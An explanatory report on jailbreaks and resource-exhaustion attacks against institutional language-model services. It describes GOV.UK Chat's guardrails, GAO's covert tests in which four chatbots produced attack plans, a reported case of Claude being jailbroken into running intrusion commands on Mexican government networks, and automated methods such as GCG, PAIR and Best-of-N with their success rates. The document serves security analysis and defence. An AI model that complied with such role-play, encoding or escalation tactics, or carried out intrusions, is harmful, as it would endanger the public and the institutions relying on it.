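# Jailbreaking and denial-of-service attacks on language models in high-volume institutional use

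## How a deployed language model handles requests and how it can be attacked

Jailbreaking and denial of service are two attacks on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its developer or operator has tried to prevent. The developer is the company that trained the model, and the operator is whoever offers it to users, such as a city council with a chatbot on its website. A denial-of-service attack makes a service slow or unavailable to its legitimate users. Either can be sent as an ordinary-looking message in the chat window.

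Hospitals, government offices, banks and universities now give large numbers of people access to language models as part of their normal work. This is what "high-volume institutional use" means, though there is no agreed minimum number of requests. These services are distinctive because the institution cannot vet each user, and many users will act on the answers in matters of health, money or legal rights.

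The British government's GOV.UK Chat, which uses official guidance to answer questions, is a useful example because its builders have published a good deal about how it works. DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, a transparency record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, describes a four-week trial in autumn 2025 with at most 2,000 users. The chatbot opened to users of the government's mobile app in a soft launch on 26 March 2026, according to the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026).

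### One question, from login to log

Suppose a claimant asks a benefits office's chatbot whether she must report that her working hours have gone up. The system first checks her login and applies a rate limit, which caps how much one user may send or consume in a given time. A per-user limit requires some way to tell users apart, which the login provides. The public can reach GOV.UK Chat only through the app. If an outside company supplies the model, it usually applies a second limit to the whole institution, so thousands of claimants may share one allowance.

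Simple pattern checks can come next. GOV.UK Chat searches each question for anything that looks like a phone number, email address or payment card number, and rejects the question if it finds one.

The request next goes to an input classifier. Safety classifiers are separate automated checks that block harmful requests or answers, and many engineers call them "guardrails". GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, uses that word only for components outside the model, placed before and after it. According to the developers' documentation, *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, the check in GOV.UK Chat is a call to a language model, which returns "pass" or "fail" on whether the question is a jailbreak attempt. A router, also a language model, sorts the question by type, such as a greeting, a request for advice or something the guidance can answer. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK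 Chat* (2026) lists protection against harmful or irrelevant questions as one purpose of this sorting.

The software now assembles the text that the answering model will read. The text starts with the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, which might tell the model to use only official guidance and to stay polite. The software also adds the claimant's own words and passages relevant to the question, which GOV.UK Chat draws from about 100,000 web pages cut into roughly 700,000 pieces. The model receives all of this through one channel. The US standards institute NIST (2025) traces many of the security weaknesses of language-model applications to this mixing of instructions and data. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says that current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" between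 the two. The system prompt therefore strongly influences the model but cannot guarantee that the model will follow it.

The model reads the assembled text and writes its answer. Before it finishes, it may make a tool call by outputting a structured request. Other software carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. A benefits chatbot might use a tool call to look up a claimant's next reporting date. GOV.UK Chat, as DSIT described it, takes no actions and makes no decisions for users, which limits what a successful attacker could do with it.

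An output classifier checks the answer before the claimant sees any of it. GOV.UK Chat sends the text to a language model again with a numbered list of things to exclude, including personal data, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric. The system stores questions, answers and the individual model responses for 12 months, and staff can look for malicious use through an administration tool.

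According to this description, a routine question triggers about four calls to a language model, and only one of them writes the answer. The checks add expense and delay. In its first plan for them, *Output guardrails* (2024), the team considered a separate call for each rule. This would have been more transparent and flexible, but the team listed extra tokens, delay, higher cost and heavier use of its rate limit as drawbacks. The current design tests the answer against all the rules together.

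Classifiers also make two kinds of mistakes. A false positive is a harmless request that the classifier blocks, and a false negative is a harmful one that it lets through. GOV.UK Chat's pattern check treats an unbroken string of sixteen digits as a card number, so a claimant who quoted a sixteen-digit reference would presumably be blocked, which would be a false positive. Loosening the rule would let her request through, but it would also let through some real card numbers. With most classifiers of a given quality, reducing one kind of error means accepting more of the other.

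False negatives are much harder to count, because they appear in an operator's log as successful conversations. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports 508 jailbreak attempts during two pilots, all of which the guardrails stopped, but that count can include only attempts that a person or a check recognised. According to DSIT's own, more cautious record, tests with the government's AI Security Institute and a separate IT security check both found that the chatbot was resilient overall but that nobody could guarantee every attempt would fail. *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* gives no error rates for either check.

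### Why a long answer costs more than a short one

Models read and write in tokens, pieces of text that are often part of a word, and providers generally bill by the token. A server answers in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it processes the whole prompt in one pass. In the second, called decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, with another pass through the model for each token. An answer of 30,000 tokens therefore takes about 30,000 passes, however short the question was. *ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on denial-of-service attacks, describes the computation needed to generate an answer as growing roughly in proportion to the answer's length.

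The two stages strain different parts of the hardware. Prefill is mostly arithmetic, and a single long prompt can keep a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that usually runs these models, fully busy (*Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage*, 2026). Each decode step does little arithmetic but has to fetch a lot of data from memory: the model's parameters, which are the billions of numbers set during training, and the KV cache.

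The KV cache is the memory a server keeps for each unfinished request. "KV" stands for key and value, two lists of numbers that the model computes for every token it has read or written. To choose the next token, the model compares its current position with all the earlier keys to determine which earlier tokens matter, then combines their values. The server stores each key and value until the answer is complete so that the model doesn't have to recompute them at every step. The cache therefore grows with every token.

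As an answer gets longer, the total number of cache reads grows faster than the cache itself. For a prompt of S tokens and an answer of T tokens, the server reads about S cache entries at the first decode step, S + 1 at the next, and about S + T at the last. The total is roughly T × S + T²/2, which matches the growth rate in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a survey of cache management. With a prompt of 2,000 tokens, an answer of 300 tokens needs about 645,000 entry reads. An answer 100 times longer, at 30,000 tokens, needs about 510 million, or nearly 800 times as many. The squared term is the larger of the two once the answer is more than twice as long as the prompt. Li and colleagues' straight-line rule is still a fair approximation for shorter answers, where fetching the parameters makes up most of the work.

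Users share a server because handling one request at a time would waste most of its capacity. Each decode step reads the entire model, which produces only one token if the server is handling a single request. If the server batches requests, one read produces a token for each of them. Early systems gathered a fixed batch and admitted no new requests until the slowest answer in it was finished. *GAUSS* (2026) recounts that a system named Orca replaced this with continuous batching, in which finished requests leave and waiting ones join after each token step.

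Batching doesn't reduce the memory each request needs for its own KV cache, though, and all the caches share the same limited memory. Once that memory is full, new requests have to wait. Long prompts can also cause delays, because a large prefill can stall decoding for other requests while it runs. Newer servers split prefill into chunks and run them between decode steps, which smooths out the delay but lowers total throughput somewhat. The claimant with her one-line question may therefore wait because of other people's requests.

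A service can run out of computing capacity without being attacked. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, cite the launch of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, which writes out long intermediate working before its answer. Heavy traffic, combined with an underestimate of how much computation this working would need, used up the available capacity and disrupted the service.

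### The attacks and how they differ

A jailbreak gets a model to give an answer that its operator tried to prevent. In a trivial example, the benefits office has told its chatbot to discuss only benefits, but a user gets a lasagne recipe by inventing a story in which a caseworker recites one. NIST groups manual jailbreak techniques into two kinds. Some exploit the conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse. Others put a request in a form that the model understands but that its safety training did not cover, such as an unusual encoding or a rarely used language. Developers worry far more about a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour, than about an isolated case like the recipe.

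In a prompt injection, the model follows instructions hidden in material it reads, such as a document or web page. For example, the claimant might upload a letter from her landlord that contains, in tiny white type, an instruction to end every reply with the word "banana". If the model's replies end that way, the injection has worked, and the claimant is its victim. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection and also has a "direct" form, in which the user supplies the instructions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* uses "prompt injection" for both. The narrower meaning is more practical for an institution because it separates a dishonest user from an honest one whose document contains hidden instructions.

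A denial-of-service attack is any attack on a system's availability. In the simplest example, a script sends the chatbot "good morning" many thousands of times a minute until nobody else can get through. Each greeting takes very little computation to answer, so the harm comes from the number of requests. Operators can often recognise such a flood by its volume, and rate limits were designed for this kind of attack.

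A resource-exhaustion attack is a denial-of-service attack in which each request uses far more computing than an ordinary one, so the attacker needs few requests. On a small, harmless scale, one user might ask for a very long list written out in full, slightly slowing everyone else's answers. Suppose a service allows each user ten requests a minute and a normal answer runs to 200 tokens. An ordinary user at the limit generates 2,000 tokens a minute. An attacker who gets 20,000 tokens per answer generates 200,000 a minute without exceeding a limit that counts only requests. Li and colleagues argue that because common safeguards count requests, they work against naive floods but still leave room for a slow, steady stream of computationally intensive requests.

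Denial of wallet harms the operator by running up its usage bill. For example, a script might send reasonable benefits questions all night. The cloud provider adds capacity to handle them, so claimants still get prompt replies, but by morning the office has spent a month's budget. *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software-security guidance, lists denial of wallet, request floods and resource-intensive queries as separate scenarios with the same underlying weakness, which is that the application lets users run the model without adequate control.

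A single attack can do several of these things at once. In June 2024, GOV.UK Chat's developers were building the service on OpenAI's models and planning a closed trial. *Handling OpenAI Rate Limits within the GOV.UK Chat Application* (2024) describes how a "viral moment" or a deliberate attack could push the service to OpenAI's per-minute cap. The team would then have to switch the application off by hand, and the prepaid allowance would drain quickly. They judged this very unlikely with a fixed number of invited users and put off an automatic remedy until the full public launch, which seems reasonable for a closed trial.

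Security practitioners now take consumption attacks more seriously. Infosecurity Magazine reports that unbounded consumption rose from tenth to sixth in OWASP's August 2026 list of language-model risks, while prompt injection stayed first. The ranking relies heavily on practitioners' judgement. OWASP says prompt injection would miss the top ten if the ranking used only recorded incidents. It explains that organisations work hard to prevent prompt injection, so fewer clean cases reach public databases.

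### Three arrangements and who controls the safeguards

Institutions use language models in three main ways. Staff may use a commercial chatbot through ordinary accounts. The institution may build a public service on a provider's API, the interface through which its software sends requests to the provider's model. Or it may run a model on its own servers. The division of control described below is typical, but contracts vary.

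| Safeguard | Staff using a commercial chatbot | Public service on a provider's API | Model on the institution's own servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login and limits per user | Institution manages accounts, provider sets usage limits | Institution, under the provider's overall limit | Institution |
| System prompt | Mainly provider | Institution | Institution |
| Model's safety training | Provider | Provider | Original developer, but the institution can alter it |
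| Input and output classifiers | Provider | Institution, in addition to any the provider runs | Institution |
| Batching and server memory | Provider | Provider | Institution |
| Cap on answer length | Provider | Institution, within the provider's maximum | Institution |
| Logs | Provider, with some access for the institution | Both | Institution |

An institution that uses a commercial chatbot mainly controls which product it chooses, who gets an account, and what staff may paste into it. The users are known employees, so deliberate jailbreaks are a smaller worry than prompt injection through the letters and web pages that staff ask the chatbot to summarise. If someone attacks the provider, the institution can only wait or switch to another tool.

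GOV.UK Chat uses the second arrangement, with an additional party involved. Anthropic developed the model, Amazon hosts it, and the government team wrote the system prompt, the router and the guardrails. The team does not train the model, and DSIT says it watches for updates that might change how the service performs. A public service like this takes requests from strangers, and its operator normally pays by use, so this arrangement is the most exposed of the three to denial of wallet.

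An institution that runs its own model pays no per-token fee and has no outside rate limit, but it becomes responsible for every safeguard in the table. Because it has a fixed number of processors, a flood of requests or a request that needs a lot of computation creates a queue rather than a larger bill. Institutions that run their own models usually choose ones with open weights, whose parameters anyone can download, including attackers. NIST warns that people with access to the parameters can remove a model's refusals by further training, and that some jailbreaks found on open models also work on closed ones. An attacker who knows which open model a hospital uses can practise on a private copy indefinitely without appearing in the hospital's logs.

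## Jailbreaks by hand: the US government's covert tests of four chatbots

A person can jailbreak a chatbot in an ordinary chat window by rewording a request after each refusal, without a private copy of the model or special equipment. In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the watchdog that works for Congress, did this to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies. They wrote and adapted the messages themselves, whereas automated jailbreaks use software to search for wording that works.

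All four chatbots gave the investigators information that could help someone plan a violent attack, according to GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026). GAO dated the report 16 October and released it on 18 November. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested it, plans hearings on AI safety in the new Congress.

### How the investigators set up the tests

GAO used survey and web-traffic data to pick the four most widely used AI platforms as of April 2026, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). After consulting experts, it chose two scenarios: a homemade bomb intended to kill or injure many people, and sabotage of the electrical grid aimed at damaging the economy. GAO randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and labelled them A to D. The published results do not show which company's platform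 each letter refers to.

The investigators assigned scenarios at random, so they could not give a chatbot the scenario on which they expected it to be weakest. But the results cannot rank the four chatbots, because each was tested on only one scenario. If platform A was jailbroken sooner than platform C, the difference could be due to the chatbots or to the subjects of their scenarios.

The most detailed account of the procedure outside the report comes from Markus Brinsa, a company founder who writes about chatbot failures, in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (2026). According to Brinsa, the investigators opened individual accounts under invented identities, posing as ordinary people who knew little about AI. They began with prewritten prompts taken from NIST, the non-profit research organisation MITRE and academic studies. When these failed on all four platforms, the investigators improvised,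 basing each new message on the chatbot's last answer, and this worked on all four.

Developers can read published jailbreak prompts and train their models to refuse them. A pre-launch test that replays a fixed list of prompts will therefore tend to make a chatbot look safer than it is against a person who adapts their prompts.

The investigators started on free accounts and later paid for Claude Pro, Google AI Pro and SuperGrok, which allowed them to send more messages. They had agreed to end each test once a platform produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without it. Every test ended in less than 12 hours. GAO cautions that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

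### What the chatbots produced

Two platforms produced plans for a vehicle bomb. In the grid scenario, one platform proposed using a drone and the other proposed firearms. All four plans named specific places in a major US city. Both bomb plans included an exact date and time, while one grid plan gave only a season and the other gave no timing.

None of the chatbots complied immediately. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* recounts that both platforms in the bomb scenario refused before giving the information. Both platforms in the grid scenario later removed some of what they had provided. Brinsa adds that they did so the day after testing, and that GAO could not tell whether the deletions were a safeguard or an error. A third company suspended the investigators' account after the test had ended. An operator might value such measures for stopping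 repeat offenders, but they came too late to keep the information from this user.

The investigators judged the plans' viability by whether a person "would likely be able to carry out plans made with the information provided". They consulted a bomb squad commander and a director at an association of electric companies. They visited suggested locations, found and photographed suggested materials, and checked whether buying them would trigger a report to the authorities. They built no device and left some steps unchecked for reasons of safety and time.

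Kevin Walsh, the GAO director responsible for the work, says in Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* that the commander looked at the bomb instructions and confirmed that the device would detonate. An expert's opinion of a written design is weaker evidence than a controlled test, but it is about as much as an investigator can responsibly get.

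The plans also contained mistakes. Site visits showed that one map had roads in the wrong place and that, in another case, high walls would have hidden the targets, according to WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026), an Associated Press story. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) notes that one proposed date did not match any scheduled event. Walsh told Cybernews that the two platforms used for the bomb plans were "free of hallucinations", meaning invented facts. This is hard to reconcile with the mistaken date, since only the bomb plans gave exact dates. GAO's own phrase, "largely viable", seems the safer description.

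### Four ways past a refusal

GAO withheld its prompts. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists four kinds of technique that GAO's report describes: role-play, encoding, disguising the purpose of a request, and gradual escalation. Outsiders cannot tell which worked on which platform. The benefits office's chatbot can illustrate each one, with the lasagne recipe again as the forbidden answer.

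In role-play, the user asks the model to speak as a character, such as a caseworker who recites recipes. Playing a character is a legitimate task that developers train models to do well. The forbidden material is written as the character's lines, so to refuse it, the model must abandon a task it would normally complete. In 2024, GAO warned of a similar technique. *GAO warns of privacy transparency issues in commercial generative AI development*, in Biometric Update, quotes its example of a user who asks for a story about how someone does a dangerous thing instead of asking for instructions. GAO called this prompt injection, using the term in its broad sense.

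Encoding changes how the request looks. The user might write "lasagne recipe" in a simple cipher or in base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The model can decode this because its training included enough similar text. But its safety training may have consisted almost entirely of requests in plain language, so it may not identify the encoded request as one to refuse. An input classifier that has not learned the encoding has the same weakness.

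A user can also word a request plainly but give an innocent reason for it. For example, someone who wants a lasagne recipe might claim to be a nutrition officer preparing a leaflet for claimants. The chatbot usually can't check this, and many people who give such reasons are telling the truth. Under OpenAI's published rules, quoted in FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), its models should refuse when the context indicates illicit intent, even if the same information would be fine in another context. The rule is sensible, but the user writes most of the context, and this is Brinsa's main criticism. Anthropic largely concedes the point. In a letter to GAO quoted by WFTV, it does not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting a request's purpose.

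Cybernews researchers had already found this weakness in 2025, in one-minute trials of several leading chatbots. According to TechRadar's *Can top AI tools be bullied into malicious work?*, indirect or research-style questions often got past refusals, and soft language worked far better than explicit slurs. Those models are now old, and the trials were too short for the long conversations that GAO's investigators used.

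Gradual escalation, which security researchers call "crescendo", spreads the request over many messages. The user asks whether food vouchers cover pasta, then what a family could cook with it, then how much cheese to buy, and finally how long to leave the dish in the oven. Each message looks like a small step from the one before, and a check applied to one message at a time may find nothing wrong. The model processes the whole conversation, but by then that includes its own helpful answers, and language models tend to continue in the style of the preceding text.

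These techniques also combine easily. A user can set up a fictional character, give the character an innocent purpose and escalate from there.

### Why safety training leaves gaps

The standard explanation of why jailbreaks work comes from *Jailbroken*, a 2023 paper by Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt. It studied OpenAI's GPT-4 and an early version of Claude, and proposed two ways in which safety training fails. NIST groups manual jailbreaks along the same lines.

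They called the first "competing objectives". Developers train a model to predict text, then to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These goals usually agree. A jailbreak is a request that makes them conflict, so that the model can refuse only by ignoring an instruction or continuing a text in an unlikely way. Role-play works this way, as does disguising the request's purpose, which strengthens the case for helping and weakens the case for refusing.

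The other failure was "mismatched generalisation", in which a model's safety training covers a far narrower range of text than its initial training. Encoding exploits this difference directly. Gradual escalation seems to exploit both failures, since it puts pressure on the model to stay consistent and produces long conversations unlike the short exchanges used in much early safety training.

Wei and colleagues tested the idea by designing new attacks around these failures. At least one of the attacks worked for every request in a set drawn from the companies' own safety tests. They also found that an older, less capable OpenAI model generally resisted base64 attacks because it couldn't read the encoding, so greater ability had created a new weakness. From this they argued that simply making models larger would not solve the problem, and that safeguards need to be as capable as the model they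 protect, since a word filter can miss requests written in ciphers that the model understands.

Developers have since narrowed these gaps considerably but unevenly. NBC News tested several OpenAI models in 2025, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI Models Caught Handing Out Weapons Instructions* summarises the results. GPT-5, then OpenAI's main model, refused in all 20 tests. The smaller GPT-5-mini complied in 49% of attempts, and two open-weight OpenAI models complied with 97.2% of 250 harmful queries.

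The result for GPT-5-mini is especially relevant to busy services because ChatGPT sometimes switched users to that model once they reached a usage limit. An institution that sends overflow traffic to a cheaper model could likewise weaken its protection at its busiest hours, with no visible change to the chatbot. The institution would need to test the fallback model as carefully as the main one.

### Objections to the GAO findings

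GAO ran four tests, one per platform. MeriTalk reports that GAO agreed with Anthropic that this was too few for statistical significance and that the results did not support comparisons among platforms. An attack method that worked only half the time would still succeed in all four tests in about one of every sixteen such studies. The tests therefore give no success rate for any chatbot, but they show that someone using common techniques could get past the safeguards on each of the four products at least once.

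Anthropic's more serious objection, reported by FedScoop, was that GAO had no baseline without a model and so could not measure "uplift", the advantage that a tool gives a user over what they could manage otherwise. To measure it, GAO would have needed a second group of investigators with the same task and the same hours but only a search engine. If that group had produced equally good plans, the chatbots would have added little. IBTimes UK reports that GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful, but said that measuring any speed advantage was outside the scope of its work.

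The study has no baseline, which weakens some of the public claims about it. Cybernews states that the chatbots took hours to do planning that would normally take weeks or months. GAO timed only the chatbots, so its tests don't support the figure of weeks or months. The claim may well be true, since a chatbot can gather scattered information and answer follow-up questions, but checking it would require timing the same planning without a chatbot.

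It is also unclear how much of each plan the chatbot wrote. According to MeriTalk, the investigators assembled the plans from the platforms' answers, outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI asked GAO to clarify where particular details came from. GAO pointed to its description of its methods and replied that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that could be used in an attack. Senator Hassan said in a statement quoted by FedScoop that a terrorist could log on and leave in under 12 hours with "a concrete playbook". This goes further than the evidence, because the chatbots provided useful material that investigators with professional experience then turned into a plan.

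Withholding the prompts was surely right, but it means outsiders cannot repeat the work. Anthropic said it could not verify the findings, and Scripps News quotes the company's request for enough detail to reproduce them and strengthen its safeguards.

None of these objections shows that the safeguards worked. The companies had tried to prevent this kind of answer, and a person without inside knowledge of their systems obtained it. The failure causes less harm if the same person could have found the material in a library, but it is relevant to a hospital or a bank either way, because the same techniques could be used to extract whatever its own chatbot is supposed to withhold.

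### Counting answers and replaying the conversation

Brinsa reports that OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the tests and judged that three, just under 1%, fell short of its current policy. Walsh told FedScoop about a similar discussion with a company he did not name, whose representatives had sorted more than 300 prompts into roughly equal thirds: harmless answers, refusals, and redirections towards something safer. "That's almost showing off their safeguards, right?" he said, but he pointed out that the investigators had still obtained what they wanted.

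Both ways of counting are accurate. A rate per response describes how the chatbot usually behaves, but an attacker cares whether any response in a long conversation is useful. If every message had an independent 1% chance of drawing out a forbidden answer, someone who sent 300 messages would have about a 95% chance of getting at least one. Real messages are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each refusal can probably do better. A 99% refusal rate is therefore weak evidence that an institution's chatbot can withstand a patient attacker.

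All four companies also objected that their products had improved since the spring. The investigators tested Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash, according to Homeland Security News Wire. To support its claim, OpenAI ran the requests behind the 325 responses on its newer model, GPT-6 Astra. IBTimes UK reports that Astra generally produced more refusals and safer alternatives. OpenAI says Astra refused the prompts behind the three substandard answers.

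This is some evidence of progress, but nobody independent of OpenAI checked it. The experiment's design also favours the newer model, because the investigators had written each message in response to an older ChatGPT's previous reply. If they had been testing Astra, they would have received different answers and tried something else. The replay therefore tests Astra against a script written for its predecessor, much like the prewritten prompts that failed on all four platforms at the start of GAO's tests. Giving a new team the same instructions and the same 24 hours would be a fairer test.

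SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, adjusts moderation to the type of account. It told GAO that paid US accounts, like those the investigators used, have a lower risk profile than free or foreign ones, which helps explain how a paying customer might meet less resistance. But the investigators had bought their subscriptions under invented identities, which shows the limit of using account details to judge risk. An institution whose staff all have paid accounts may not get the provider's strictest checks.

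### The theft of data from Mexican government agencies

GAO's investigators obtained plans but did not carry them out. In a case that became public in February 2026, a hacker reportedly jailbroke Claude and used it to break into government systems in Mexico. Most public information about the case comes from Gambit Security, an Israeli cybersecurity company that found records of the hacker's conversations, and from Bloomberg's reporting on its research.

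According to Gambit, the campaign began in December 2025 and lasted about a month. The hacker wrote to Claude in Spanish, asked it to role-play as an expert hacker, and disguised the purpose by claiming to be taking part in a bug bounty, a scheme in which an organisation pays outsiders to find and report security flaws. Claude at first objected that someone doing legitimate work of this kind would have no need to hide their actions. The hacker then stopped arguing and supplied detailed instructions, and Claude complied. Gambit says Claude went on to run thousands of commands on government networks.

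Gambit put the stolen data at about 150 gigabytes, including material related to 195 million taxpayer records, as well as voter records and government employees' login details. Mexico has about 130 million inhabitants, so the taxpayer records might include companies, duplicates or people who have died.

Anthropic said that it had investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts involved. Its statement confirms that someone misused Claude, but not how much data left the agencies. Gambit said the hacker had also asked ChatGPT for advice on moving through the networks. OpenAI acknowledged that the hacker had tried to use its models in ways that broke its rules and said it had banned the accounts, but maintained that the models had refused to help. Gambit had named Mexico's national electoral institute and the state government of Jalisco as victims. The institute said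 it had found no breach, and Jalisco denied that the hacker had entered its systems.

If Gambit's account is right, the case answers one objection to GAO's tests, that a chatbot merely supplies information a search engine might have provided, because here the model wrote and ran the commands. How much the model helped is still uncertain, since a skilled hacker might have managed the same intrusion with ordinary tools. The agencies could not have prevented the jailbreak by improving any chatbot of their own, because the hacker used a commercial account with an outside company. Their protection depended on the security of their networks and on how quickly Anthropic noticed the misuse.

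## Automated jailbreaks and safety classifiers: Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

GAO's investigators had to read each refusal and write the next message themselves, which took hours. A program can do this work, sometimes in under a minute, and researchers have published several since 2023. Developers have added safety classifiers that can block a harmful answer the model would otherwise have given. Anthropic, which develops Claude, has published an unusually detailed account of one such defence, Constitutional Classifiers.

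### Three ways to automate the search

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which leaves the forbidden request unchanged and adds a suffix, a string of tokens that is often meaningless to people. GCG searches for a suffix that makes the model likely to begin its answer by agreeing, because a model that has started to comply tends to continue.

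GCG needs a model whose parameters the attacker can read. The program uses the parameters to calculate a gradient, which estimates how much each possible change to the suffix would raise the probability of an agreeable opening. It tests a sample of the most promising changes, keeps the best one and repeats the process. Zou and colleagues optimised a single suffix for many requests on several small open models, then tried it on commercial models whose parameters they could not read. It succeeded up to 84% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but only 2.1% of the time on Claude. They suggested that it transferred so well to OpenAI's models because one of the open models, Vicuna, had been trained on ChatGPT's answers.

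Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) compared GCG with their own method, PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*. GCG used about 256,000 queries for each forbidden request, while PAIR used at most 90 and needed no access to the target model's parameters. PAIR automates what GAO's investigators did by hand. An "attacker" model rewrites the request and sends it to the target, and a third model judges the answer. If the attempt fails, the attacker model receives the prompt, the refusal and the judge's score, and writes a new version.

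PAIR got forbidden answers from GPT-4 for 48% of 100 test requests, averaging about 24 queries per success. It succeeded on 73% with Google's Gemini-Pro, and on 3% and 0% with two early versions of Claude. These rates depend on the judge used to decide whether an answer counts as a jailbreak. On a sample of answers, the judge Chao and colleagues chose missed 47% of the jailbreaks identified by a panel of human experts. They chose it because it seldom labeled a harmless answer as a jailbreak.

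Best-of-N makes small random changes to a request, such as scrambling letters or capitalizing some of them, and sends each version until one gets through. It needs no attacker model. Hughes, Price and colleagues tested this on 159 harmful requests in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024). Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of them when asked once in plain wording, 41% with 100 variations of each request, and 78% with 10,000. GPT-4o reached 50% after 100 variations, at a cost of $9, and 89% after 10,000.

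The method works because a model's output is partly random and because small changes in wording shift the odds of a refusal. Luck plays a large part. When Hughes and colleagues sent a successful prompt again, it worked only about 20% of the time. Repeating the plain request also succeeds sometimes, but much less often. After 500 attempts on Gemini Pro, varied requests had succeeded 3.5 times as often as repeated ones.

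Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law to the growth in success, −log(ASR) = a × N^(−b), where ASR is the share of requests that succeed within N attempts, and a and b are constants for each model. Every tenfold increase in attempts shrinks −log(ASR) by the same factor. Judging by the Claude figures, it roughly halves each time, which would put success after 1,000 attempts at about 63%. They used only the first 1,000 attempts on each model to predict the success rate after 10,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text.

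A mixture of easy and hard requests can produce a curve like this. If a request has a 1% chance of success on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63%. A request with a 0.01% chance needs 10,000 attempts to reach the same odds. The average success rate over many requests therefore rises quickly at first and then more and more slowly. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the result is a clean power law, so forecasts far beyond the measured range are unreliable. But there was no obvious number of attempts after which the remaining requests were safe. Under a limit of ten requests a minute, an attacker could send 100 variations in ten minutes and 10,000 in about 17 hours.

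### How current models fare

Developers have since replaced the models in these experiments, so the old success rates no longer describe the leading chatbots. According to *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026), the latest models defend better against GCG suffixes. The most detailed recent figures on attacks that adapt to refusals come from Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026). Franco attacked three of Anthropic's models with 7,826 harmful requests on subjects from fraud to child safety, and counted an attempt as a jailbreak only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, agreed that the answer was harmful.

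| Attack | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises, such as encodings | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| A single persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| PAIR | 7.66% | 4.70% (partial run) | Not tested |
| Tree search, which explores several rewordings at once | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

Fixed disguises have almost stopped working on these models, but programs that learn from refusals still succeed on several of every hundred requests. Most successes came within one or two rounds of rewriting. The newest model, Fable 5.1, did worst on the two attacks that all three models faced, but Franco used a newer attacker model against it, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. Fable 5 did best partly because it often gave no answer. On the requests it answered, tree search succeeded about as often as against Opus 4.8.

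Franco did not run Best-of-N, so the low figures for fixed disguises do not measure how well these models would resist thousands of random variations of one request.

Resistance to jailbreaks also differs widely between companies' models. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI looked for universal jailbreaks using combinations of 67 known techniques. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, counted a combination as universal if it worked more than 75% of the time in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Of 1,000 random combinations, 63 were universal against Grok 4.5 and 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of 500 combinations chosen by experts, 385 were universal against Grok 4.5 and 231 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither method found any against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

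Finding a universal jailbreak by random search cost an average of about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini, so an institution's choice of supplier can considerably affect its protection. Timm and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, so their results of zero for Claude and GPT are consistent with Franco's. They recommend several independent layers of screening, so that one can catch what another misses.

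### From written rules to a trained classifier

Constitutional Classifiers are an example of such screening. They work alongside the model's training to refuse, and Anthropic designed them mainly to stop universal jailbreaks in a few very dangerous subjects. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company built them.

The developers start by writing a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifiers should block and allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed list includes high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals. Without the allowed list, a classifier could easily learn to block anything that mentions chemistry.

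Next, a language model turns the rules into training examples. Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" model, one not trained to refuse, because an ordinary model would decline to write the harmful examples. The model writes questions on every item in the constitution, along with harmful and harmless answers. Other programs translate and paraphrase these examples and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. The developers also add many harmless questions, again to reduce false positives. If a new danger appears, they can revise the rules and generate new examples without waiting to collect enough real attacks.

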